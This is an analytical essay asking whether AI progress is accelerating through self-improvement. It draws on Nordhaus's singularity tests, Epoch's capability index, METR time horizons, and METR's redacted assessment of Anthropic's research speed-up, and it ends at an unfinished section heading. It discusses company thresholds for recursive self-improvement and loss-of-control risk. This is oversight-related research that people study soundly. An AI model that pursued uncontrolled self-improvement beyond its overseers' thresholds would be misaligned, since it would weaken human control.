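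Computers are the usual precedent. Companies invested heavily in them in the 1970s and 1980s, but American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. He et al. draw the same comparison for their software company, which reached its target only in the tenth month, after changing how it reviewed code.

A lag can excuse any disappointing result, because supporters can say the gains are still to come. The argument becomes testable only when they say in advance how long the lag should be and what should happen in the meantime. If the argument is right, firms that adopted AI early and reorganised should pull ahead of similar firms that bought the same tools and changed nothing, and the lead should grow with the years since adoption. Firms should also be spending unusually large amounts of staff time on retraining and redesign now, because the later gains depend on that investment.

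If researchers followed such firms for five years and those that reorganised early were still no more productive than the others, that would refute the argument as applied to AI, at least for a lag of that length. A single year of national data, weak or strong, can't settle the question. Ten months of data from one company fit the argument, but they also fit the simpler explanation that developers just needed practice.

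### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus asked what an economy would look like if it were approaching a singularity, by which he meant that progress in computing and AI makes economic growth itself accelerate, eventually past 20% a year. An economy needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. If cheap information can replace these other inputs, firms use more and more of it, and growth speeds up. If it can't, the scarce inputs limit growth however fast computers improve, just as the steps that aren't sped up limit the overall gain in Amdahl's law.

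Even in the favourable case, growth can take decades to accelerate. In one simulation, Nordhaus assumed that information capital (computers, software and similar assets) improved by 10% a year and could fairly easily substitute for labour. Growth took about 70 years to explode. Labour's share of income shrank towards zero, but wages still exploded because total income grew faster than that share fell.

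He then derived six tests and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| Variable | What an approaching singularity predicts | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of replacing labour with capital | Elasticity above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Positive: up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
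| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Negative: slowly falling |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Productivity outside the computer industry | Rising, if official figures miss gains from computing | Negative |

The last test addresses the objection that statistics miss much of what computers contribute. If firms in other industries had better computers than the data show, their output should have grown faster than their measured inputs could explain. Nordhaus found no broad sign of that.

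For the two positive tests, Nordhaus asked when the trend would reach the level at which growth explodes. In his simulation, that happens when capital receives about 80% of income, and at the pace since 2000 the United States would get there around 2100. Labour's share of output in the third quarter of 2026 was 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947, which leaves 47% for everything else. At Nordhaus's rate of increase, reaching 80% would still take another 70 years. But a straight line is a poor way to forecast a process that is supposed to accelerate, and his own simulation stays nearly flat for decades before rising sharply.

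In the discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, readers of the version Nordhaus published in 2021 made the related objection that he relied on a fairly short run of data and a model with strong assumptions.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates Nordhaus's six tests. It keeps productivity growth and the two shares. It drops substitution, which is hard to estimate promptly, and the productivity that official accounts miss, which nobody regularly measures. It also drops the ratio of capital to output. The lab doubts that this ratio should rise, because each machine in an automated economy might eventually produce far more. If so, Nordhaus's negative result on that test wasn't evidence for or against a singularity.

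The tracker's twelve indicators also include series such as interest rates and electricity generation. On July 1, 2026, the tracker rated two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

The two strong ratings are weaker evidence of an explosion than they sound. They went to capital's share of income and to the share of software and research in business assets, which have both been rising for years. The lab compares each series with what would have happened if its trend had stopped in 2010, so a series that keeps rising at its old pace can earn a strong rating. An explosion would require a break from the old trend. Such a break would matter most in the growth of output and productivity, which was still rated neutral.

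One of the new indicators is directly relevant to an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines. It measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, across the whole supply chain. If capital's share reached 100%, the industry could reproduce its own equipment without labour. That share has been flat or falling slightly.

### Why a software explosion could come first

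An intelligence explosion confined to AI software could begin before any of these numbers changed. It would take place inside a few companies, on chips they had already bought. National accounts record chip purchases, but not an algorithm that halves the cost of training the next model. If a company moved chips from serving paying customers to research, its sales would fall, and measured output might fall too.

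Official statistics also arrive late. The productivity figures for July to September 2026 came out on November 5, and the same release revised the previous quarter's figure from 1.4% to 2.1%. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives a roughly 40% chance that three years of AI progress happen within four months of full automation. An explosion that began on July 1 could therefore have produced three years of progress before the first productivity figures for that quarter came out.

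National data that show no unusual growth are therefore strong evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but almost no evidence about whether a software explosion is starting. Interest rates are a partial exception, because they depend on what people expect. Investors who foresaw explosive growth would save less and demand a higher return, so rates could rise years before output did. The Stanford tracker lists American real interest rates as mild evidence. But rates also rise for ordinary reasons such as government borrowing, and investors can't react to progress that the companies keep secret.

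## Whether AI capabilities are growing at a rising rate

Two public measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, track AI models from release to release. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Both measures have risen faster since 2024 than before. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether the pace rose again in 2026, partly because the answer depends on the scale used.

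### How Epoch AI builds its index

No single test covers more than a few years of progress. GPT-4 would solve almost none of the FrontierMath problems that GPT-6 Astra solves, and the exams that challenged GPT-4 no longer separate the best models. Epoch AI therefore links tests through the models that have taken several of them. In spring 2026 the index combined 37 benchmarks, according to Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

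Epoch assumes that each model has an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and that the gap between them determines the expected score:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

The slope, a, measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch's software finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. These numbers have no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

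On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.2, a model with an ability of 140 scores 12%, one at 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 88% and one at 170 scores 98%. The last ten points of ability add only ten percentage points to the score. Small errors in the score also matter more near the top, where the difference between 97% and 98% corresponds to two index points, ten times as much as a percentage point in the middle. The index therefore needs benchmarks on which even the best models often fail.

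Each point on Epoch's index multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed amount, much as Elo points do in chess, because of the curve Epoch chose to relate the index to benchmark scores. Epoch could stretch the top of the scale, change the curve to match, and fit the same scores equally well. The benchmark scores alone therefore can't show whether progress is steady or accelerating.

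The choice of benchmarks matters too. Todd's best guess is that mathematics has more influence on the top of Epoch's index, whereas Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. This puts very different tasks on one scale, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The original suite ran from single steps of a few seconds to research problems of eight hours. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

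success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was about one hour. Taken literally, the curve through those two points would put the 99% horizon at about 11 seconds, but METR doesn't report that level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

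METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. By 2026 it was running out of hard ones. According to METR (2026), the January version of the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress if time horizons double every four months. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview only a lower bound of 16 hours and warned that longer measurements were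 unreliable.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with harder tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The update also includes tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of them useful. This shows that models do this task poorly, but a test that every model fails can't show how fast they are improving.

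In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's human times come from a small, biased sample of people and that its tasks are unrealistic, since a computer marks the answers and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. These are good reasons not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can do any week-long job, but they matter less for the growth rate. If METR overstated every human time by half, each horizon would be too long but the doubling time would stay the same. A percentage error that grew with task length would distort the trend, however, and METR has to estimate the human times for most of its longest tasks.

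### Why the scale matters

If Epoch doubled every number on its index, a gain of 14 points a year would become 28, but the ratio between the rates of progress in any two periods would stay the same. Stretching some parts of the scale more than others can change that ratio. The table gives invented figures for one model a year.

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Price customers pay for a day's use |
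|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 hour | $10 |
| 2 | 110 | 2 hours | $20 |
| 3 | 120 | 8 hours | $40 |
| 4 | 130 | 64 hours | $80 |
| 5 | 140 | 1,024 hours | $160 |

The index rises in a straight line. The time horizon doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, three times in the third and four times in the fourth, so it accelerates even when measured in doublings. The price doubles every year. All three columns describe the same five models, so we have to choose which quantity matters before asking whether progress is accelerating.

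Human time is the most popular choice. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five index points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, a steady gain of 14 points a year would double the horizon every 4.3 months, close to what METR finds. So far, linear growth on the index has roughly corresponded to exponential growth in human time.

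That relationship may not last. Todd reports that many people expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because the planning and error correction needed for a task of several weeks should also work for one of several months. A commenter on his post disagrees, noting that a junior programmer who can manage a project of several weeks isn't automatically ready to lead one of several years. If the expectation is right, doubling times would shrink even if people did all the AI research, so an accelerating horizon would not be enough to show that AI was improving itself.

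Costs have a natural zero and unit. Todd gives the example of an hour-long coding task that costs $30 when a person does it and $0.30 when AI does it. If the cost of the same result halves more and more quickly, that acceleration doesn't depend on the choice of scale. But cost comparisons leave out tasks that no earlier model could do at any price. For the explosion claim, the most useful comparison is of the computing power needed to train a model of fixed ability, because that is what software efficiency means in the growth model.

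Economic value is harder to measure. Todd likes revenue because companies can't easily game it. By his figures, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and combined growth speeds up as the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. If one company earns $90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $10 and multiplies its revenue by ten, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes.

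### Trends in released models

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 1, 2026, gives about 14 points a year since September 2024. Together they show that the rate clearly rose once, in 2024, with no sign that it kept rising afterwards, though a two-year average could hide a change in the last few months.

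Comparing only a handful of models can give a different impression, because small errors in their scores have a large effect on the calculated rate when the models are close together in time, as o1 and GPT-5 are at eight months apart. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The gains between them were about 9, 12 and 16 points a year, which looks like continuing acceleration. If GPT-5's true score were 1.5 points higher, however, the last two rates would both be about 14 points a year.

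METR's doubling times have also become shorter, depending on the period and the tasks.

| Period | Test suite | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Original | About 7 months |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days |
| Latest estimate | November 2026 | About 3.6 months |

The periods overlap, and METR warns that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. METR's March 2026 correction also lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so 89 days is probably too short.

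The essay *METR Time Horizons*, which discusses the January suite, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, training in which models learn from success and failure, takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by adding 9% to its total, but a company that already uses half must multiply its total by 5.5. The November estimate, a doubling time of 3.6 months, also equals about tenfold growth a year, so it suggests neither the predicted slowdown nor a further acceleration. This is weak evidence, because the two estimates use different tasks.

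Later releases haven't settled the matter. The blogger Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 have nearly the same score on Epoch's index. OpenAI has its own version of the index, but Zvi thinks it has too few data points to show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is above the trend.

### Todd's question about early 2026

Todd, who founded the non-profit 80,000 Hours, wrote his article after Anthropic released two models in quick succession. Opus 4.6 came less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview followed two months later. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Outsiders converted Mythos's score to Epoch's scale and found it roughly on trend. A commenter pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic data, so they aren't independent.

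Todd considered four explanations. First, Mythos might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals. Second, Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring future progress forward without raising the long-term rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Third, AI might have learned general skills that make long tasks much easier. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast. Todd thought the first two explanations most plausible. He estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, which was too little to explain Mythos.

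Todd also said what he would look for next, including the 80% horizon of Mythos, which he expected to be about six hours. Naam reports that METR estimated it at three hours, half of what Todd expected but three times the level of Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Doubling every four months would have raised it only 1.4-fold in that time. Todd also wanted to know whether the next one or two big releases would be above trend on the index. GPT-6 Astra was only a point or two above a line that starts at GPT-5 and rises 14 or 15 points a year.

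Others see a jump with the larger Mythos model. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could support a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, but argues that its unreleased models count against this. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fits the same data with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The jump and the faster rate could both be real, but with so few models it is hard to say how much each contributed.

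### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist whose September article appeared on the blog Noahpinion, expects very fast progress but no explosion soon. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists among his main points that progress shows no sign of accelerating yet. Epoch's figure of 14 points a year supports this.

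Much of his other evidence concerns AI's level of ability rather than how fast it is growing. In OpenAI's records of its own research work from January to July 2026, AI completed 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes without help. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes, while benchmarks suggested about four hours. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could run a research programme alone. But if benchmarks always overstated the horizon by a factor of 16, they would still give the right growth rate.

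Naam made the more relevant claim in November, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. He puts that horizon at 16 minutes after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and Google's at nine.

The results are different at a lower success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two lengths of task. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates based on the type of curve METR uses, and they assume that the typical task in each group takes 2.8 or 5.7 hours.

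| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely moved, as Naam says, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. AI got much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable at short ones. The 80% horizon is more relevant to a research loop without people, because ten steps that each have an 80% chance of success will all succeed only 11% of the time. If people check the work and discard failures, a system that succeeds half the time can already save them a lot of effort.

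These estimates depend on extending the curve well below two hours. The mix of tasks may also have changed, and success varies greatly by task type, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models. Data from two dates can't show whether the rate of improvement rose.

### What the next releases should show

The table gives the index points that each reading might predict for the best model over three releases, four months apart. The steady trend uses Epoch's rate of 14 points a year. The faster rate is 1.63 times that, a ratio taken from dprkay. The figures for the jump and for continuing acceleration are invented. The jump comes at the first release, and under continuing acceleration each gain is a third larger than the last.

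| Reading | First gain | Second gain | Third gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 14 |
| Single jump, then the old rate | 9.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 19 |
| One lasting rise in the rate | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 23 |
| Continuing acceleration | 4.7 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 19 |

If Naam is right, the gains should look like the first row. If Todd is right that an unusually large training run caused the jump, they should look like the second row, or the first if the jump is already over. An intelligence explosion would require the pattern in the last row to continue for many more releases.

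The jump and the continuing acceleration produce the same total, so the order of the gains could distinguish them but a record score after a year couldn't. But scores contain errors. If each score is typically off by one point, the difference between the third gain and the first is typically off by two, because it depends on four scores. Under continuing acceleration that difference is 3.6 points, less than twice the typical error. Three releases would probably be enough to tell an acceleration from a jump, but not from a steady trend.

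Other observations would help to distinguish them:

- Doubling times on METR's new tasks keep shrinking over several releases, for example from 3.6 months to 3 and then 2.5, while the best models still fail many of the tasks. The evidence would be stronger if METR timed people on the longest tasks.
- A company trains a new model every few months with the same amount of compute, and each gains more than the last. A jump from a larger model would disappear in this comparison, and so would any acceleration the company had bought with more chips.
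- Small models speed up as well as the largest ones.
- The best score from any company rises faster and faster. A company that is catching up can accelerate for a year without moving the frontier.
- Success on a fixed set of real research tasks rises faster with each release, at both the 50% and the 80% level.
- The acceleration shows up in human time and in the cost of a fixed result as well as on the index, which would make it unlikely that the choice of scale had produced it.

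## Whether AI itself is causing the acceleration

Anthropic and OpenAI have both set thresholds in advance for how much their models can contribute to AI research before the models count as a serious risk. The companies define these thresholds differently, so a model can cross one company's threshold without being near the other's.

### Thresholds set in advance

Anthropic's threshold is research that moves twice as fast as it would without AI. According to Benzinga (2026), the company judged in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by that much. Because the comparison isn't with last year's pace, a company that doubled its pace by doubling its staff wouldn't have crossed the threshold. A company could also cross it without speeding up, if ideas had become so hard to find that its researchers would have slowed to half speed without AI.

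Anthropic also lowered its confidence in that judgement because models had begun to max out its most concrete tests. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less reassuring. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private one that a leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

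The twofold threshold fixes a gap in Anthropic's earlier reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and objected that the argument overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model rates High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It rates Critical if it can do AI research entirely by itself. Signs of that would be an AI research scientist better than any human, or several months in which each new generation of models took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A model could therefore rate High without any change in the pace of progress, while the second sign of Critical is a fivefold increase in that pace, far above Anthropic's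 factor of two.

### The companies' own measures

Anthropic publishes the share of its research tasks that Claude "leads", meaning that people supervise only at a high level. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. *2027*, a post on the blog therandomarchivist, reports that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks and that about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on the company's main internal platform. Anthropic's own models rated the tasks. A constant bias in their ratings wouldn't explain the rise, but it could make the 26% too high. The measure also doesn't show how much faster the research went. Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks because people gave it thousands of small ones that they would otherwise have skipped.

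OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI both set the goal and measured whether it had been met. By August, its research staff were using 3.1 days of agent working time for every human working day, according to therandomarchivist. This figure counts how long agents run, so an agent that runs all day and fails adds as much to it as one that succeeds.

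Executives' remarks are even harder to use as evidence, because executives mean different things by recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". In his September essay, Amodei used it for "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", which had clearly begun. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", but he described researchers and models working together, which fits Amodei's definition but not the stricter one in *When AI builds itself*.

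### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By far the best outside evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR's staff worked from August 12 to October 29 to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. In October, METR had proposed a list of such questions that it said the public needs answered to judge the risk of losing control of AI. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints part of the assessment in German, refers to that list.

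Zvi quotes METR's summary of what it could see, which included benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, code output and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though not on especially sensitive topics. Anthropic refused a few requests for data. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. METR takes no payment for such work, but the companies give it free use of their models.

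METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

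This result depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three recent ones, known only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR dated models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. The newer models raised an earlier Anthropic estimate, published with its model Haiku 5.5, from 1.7 to 1.9. They also made a lasting rise in the rate look more plausible than a single jump at Mythos.

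The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The result therefore depends on the choice of scale, as with Epoch's index.

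*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Both figures could be right if Anthropic had been behind. Suppose the industry's best models gained 14 points a year throughout, while Anthropic's gained 10 a year before October 2025 and 19 afterwards. Anthropic's rate would have risen 1.9-fold, but it would now be only about 1.4 times the industry's. The numbers for Anthropic are invented, but the example shows why one company's acceleration is weak evidence of an acceleration at the frontier.

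METR based its estimate of "about twice" on all its evidence, including some that the public can't see. Most of the project's staff agreed with the estimate, but some did not. The result had surprised them, because they had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on compute to prevent a marked acceleration unless some other input grew remarkably fast. Zvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

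### Rival causes

More computing power is the obvious alternative explanation, since bigger training runs have driven much of AI's progress. METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, because it found no acceleration in the growth of Anthropic's training compute, and steady growth in compute should bring steady progress. This is METR's firmest causal finding, but it doesn't rule out more spending on experiments, data and people.

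Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano looked at these wider inputs and concluded that faster growth in spending could account for much of the speed-up, though they did not settle how much AI contributed. Their finding may conflict with METR's less than it seems to, because a company that runs 30,000 agents has to pay for the chips they run on. If that bill counts as an input, the growth in spending partly reflects greater use of AI. Separating the two effects would require knowing how much of the extra money went on running AI.

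One of the researchers METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. As a rough estimate, if computing power supplies half of all progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and that half continued at its previous pace, software progress would have to become 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast. In the growth model, this takes 2.8 times the research effort if researchers never get in each other's way (λ = 1), and almost eight times the effort if λ is 0.5, on top of the usual yearly growth. Hiring on that scale within a year is hard to believe, but hiring could still account for part of the rise. A few exceptional recruits could also have a disproportionate effect.

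New training methods are harder to rule out. Reinforcement learning might explain part of Anthropic's rise in late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role. *METR Time Horizons* expects the boost from reinforcement learning to fade, but the faster pace had lasted about a year by the time the models of July to October 2026 finished training. That is evidence that reinforcement learning isn't the whole explanation. But a second new method might have arrived as the first faded. If researchers found it by testing hundreds of ideas with AI's help, it isn't clear how much credit AI should get.

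A slow earlier period would make any later rise look bigger. METR lists this among the main reasons it may have overstated the acceleration, and Naam thinks much of Anthropic's rise came from catching up. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 is what one would expect if he is at least partly right. Catching up is easier than leading because rivals' products show what is possible and some of their methods become known.

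Finally, Anthropic may have become better at training models for the kind of task its index contains. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to messier ones. This could happen without any cheating, because AI can now write large numbers of training exercises that a computer can mark, so scores on similar tasks would rise first. The index may also understate progress, since METR notes that it has sometimes risen more slowly than models' practical usefulness.

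### Where the 80% comes from

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration as of October 2026. It used judgement rather than a formula to reach this number, weighing the evidence for AI against hiring and the other causes. It had excluded faster growth in training compute as a cause, and its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. People also gave concrete accounts of how AI might do this. One researcher, for example, explained that staff used to skip experiments when an idea took a day or two to code, and now try far more ideas.

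There were good reasons to call the judgement about AI's role in the acceleration uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and METR's researchers didn't know how to combine it all. Interviews are also weak evidence on this point, because people can notice that they code faster with AI but can't observe what the company would have achieved without it.

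METR claims less than the common summary, "AI has doubled Anthropic's pace". If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The table shows the same calculation for METR's whole range and for three possible values of AI's share.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | AI causes half of the rise | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
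|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 2.14 | 3 |

By this calculation, METR's central figures put Anthropic below its threshold of twice the pace without AI. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in a comment quoted by Zvi that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. If the test is two years of earlier progress in one year, an index growing 1.9 times as fast comes very close, and METR's judgement of "about twice" meets it. The table's figures may also be slightly too low, because they leave out the help researchers already had from AI before October 2025, which a comparison with no AI would include.

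The 80% also applies to October 2026, not to the whole year. METR thinks AI's share of the extra progress grew over time. If that share rose steadily from 40% at the start of the year to 80% at the end, AI caused about 60% of the extra progress overall.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for themselves in informal Slack polls, which they answered by choosing an emoji. According to Brinsa, they said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work in October, though Infobae describes 12 as the top of the range. The figure of 12 was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

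METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a personal gain is different from a gain for the company. Even if AI did multiply every researcher's effort by 12, the company's pace could roughly double. If λ is 0.5, software progress becomes √12, or about 3.5, times as fast. If the half of progress that comes from computing power continues as before, the total is (1 + 3.5) ÷ 2, or a little over 2.2 times the old pace. Queues for chips and long training runs would reduce it further.

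The same calculation can start from METR's result. If the overall pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the rise, software progress is about 2.1 times as fast as it would be without AI. Research effort must then have grown 2.1-fold if λ is 1, or 4.6-fold if λ is 0.5. Both figures are well below 12-fold, so the staff probably overestimated, unless researchers duplicate each other's work even more than a λ of 0.5 implies.

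Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a test. If AI makes staff four times as productive, the company should be equally willing to keep its AI tools or to give them up and have every employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The post's author considered a true fourfold gain very unlikely, and would have expected powerful AI much sooner if it were real. Similarly, a researcher who reports a twelvefold gain should be willing to trade AI for eleven assistants exactly as good as she is. Few people who give their estimate by clicking on an emoji will have made this comparison.

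### What Anthropic kept back

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR could publish its broad conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and indicate where its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

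Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would add to the danger METR is worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the costs. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy.

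His argument is a good reason to hide a training method, but a weaker reason to hide totals, such as how fast research staff or spending on agents has grown, since a competitor can't copy those. Critics who agree on little else objected to the redactions. Naam, who doubts that an explosion is near, calls them irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published detailed records of how often AI succeeds at its research tasks. Zvi, who thinks an explosion may be less than a year away, wants Congress to obtain the full report.

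The hidden evidence matters most for predicting what happens next. METR found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. It also reported that AI can't yet contribute very significantly, without human help, to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR's finding fits both a single doubling of the pace and the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

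### OpenAI's High rating

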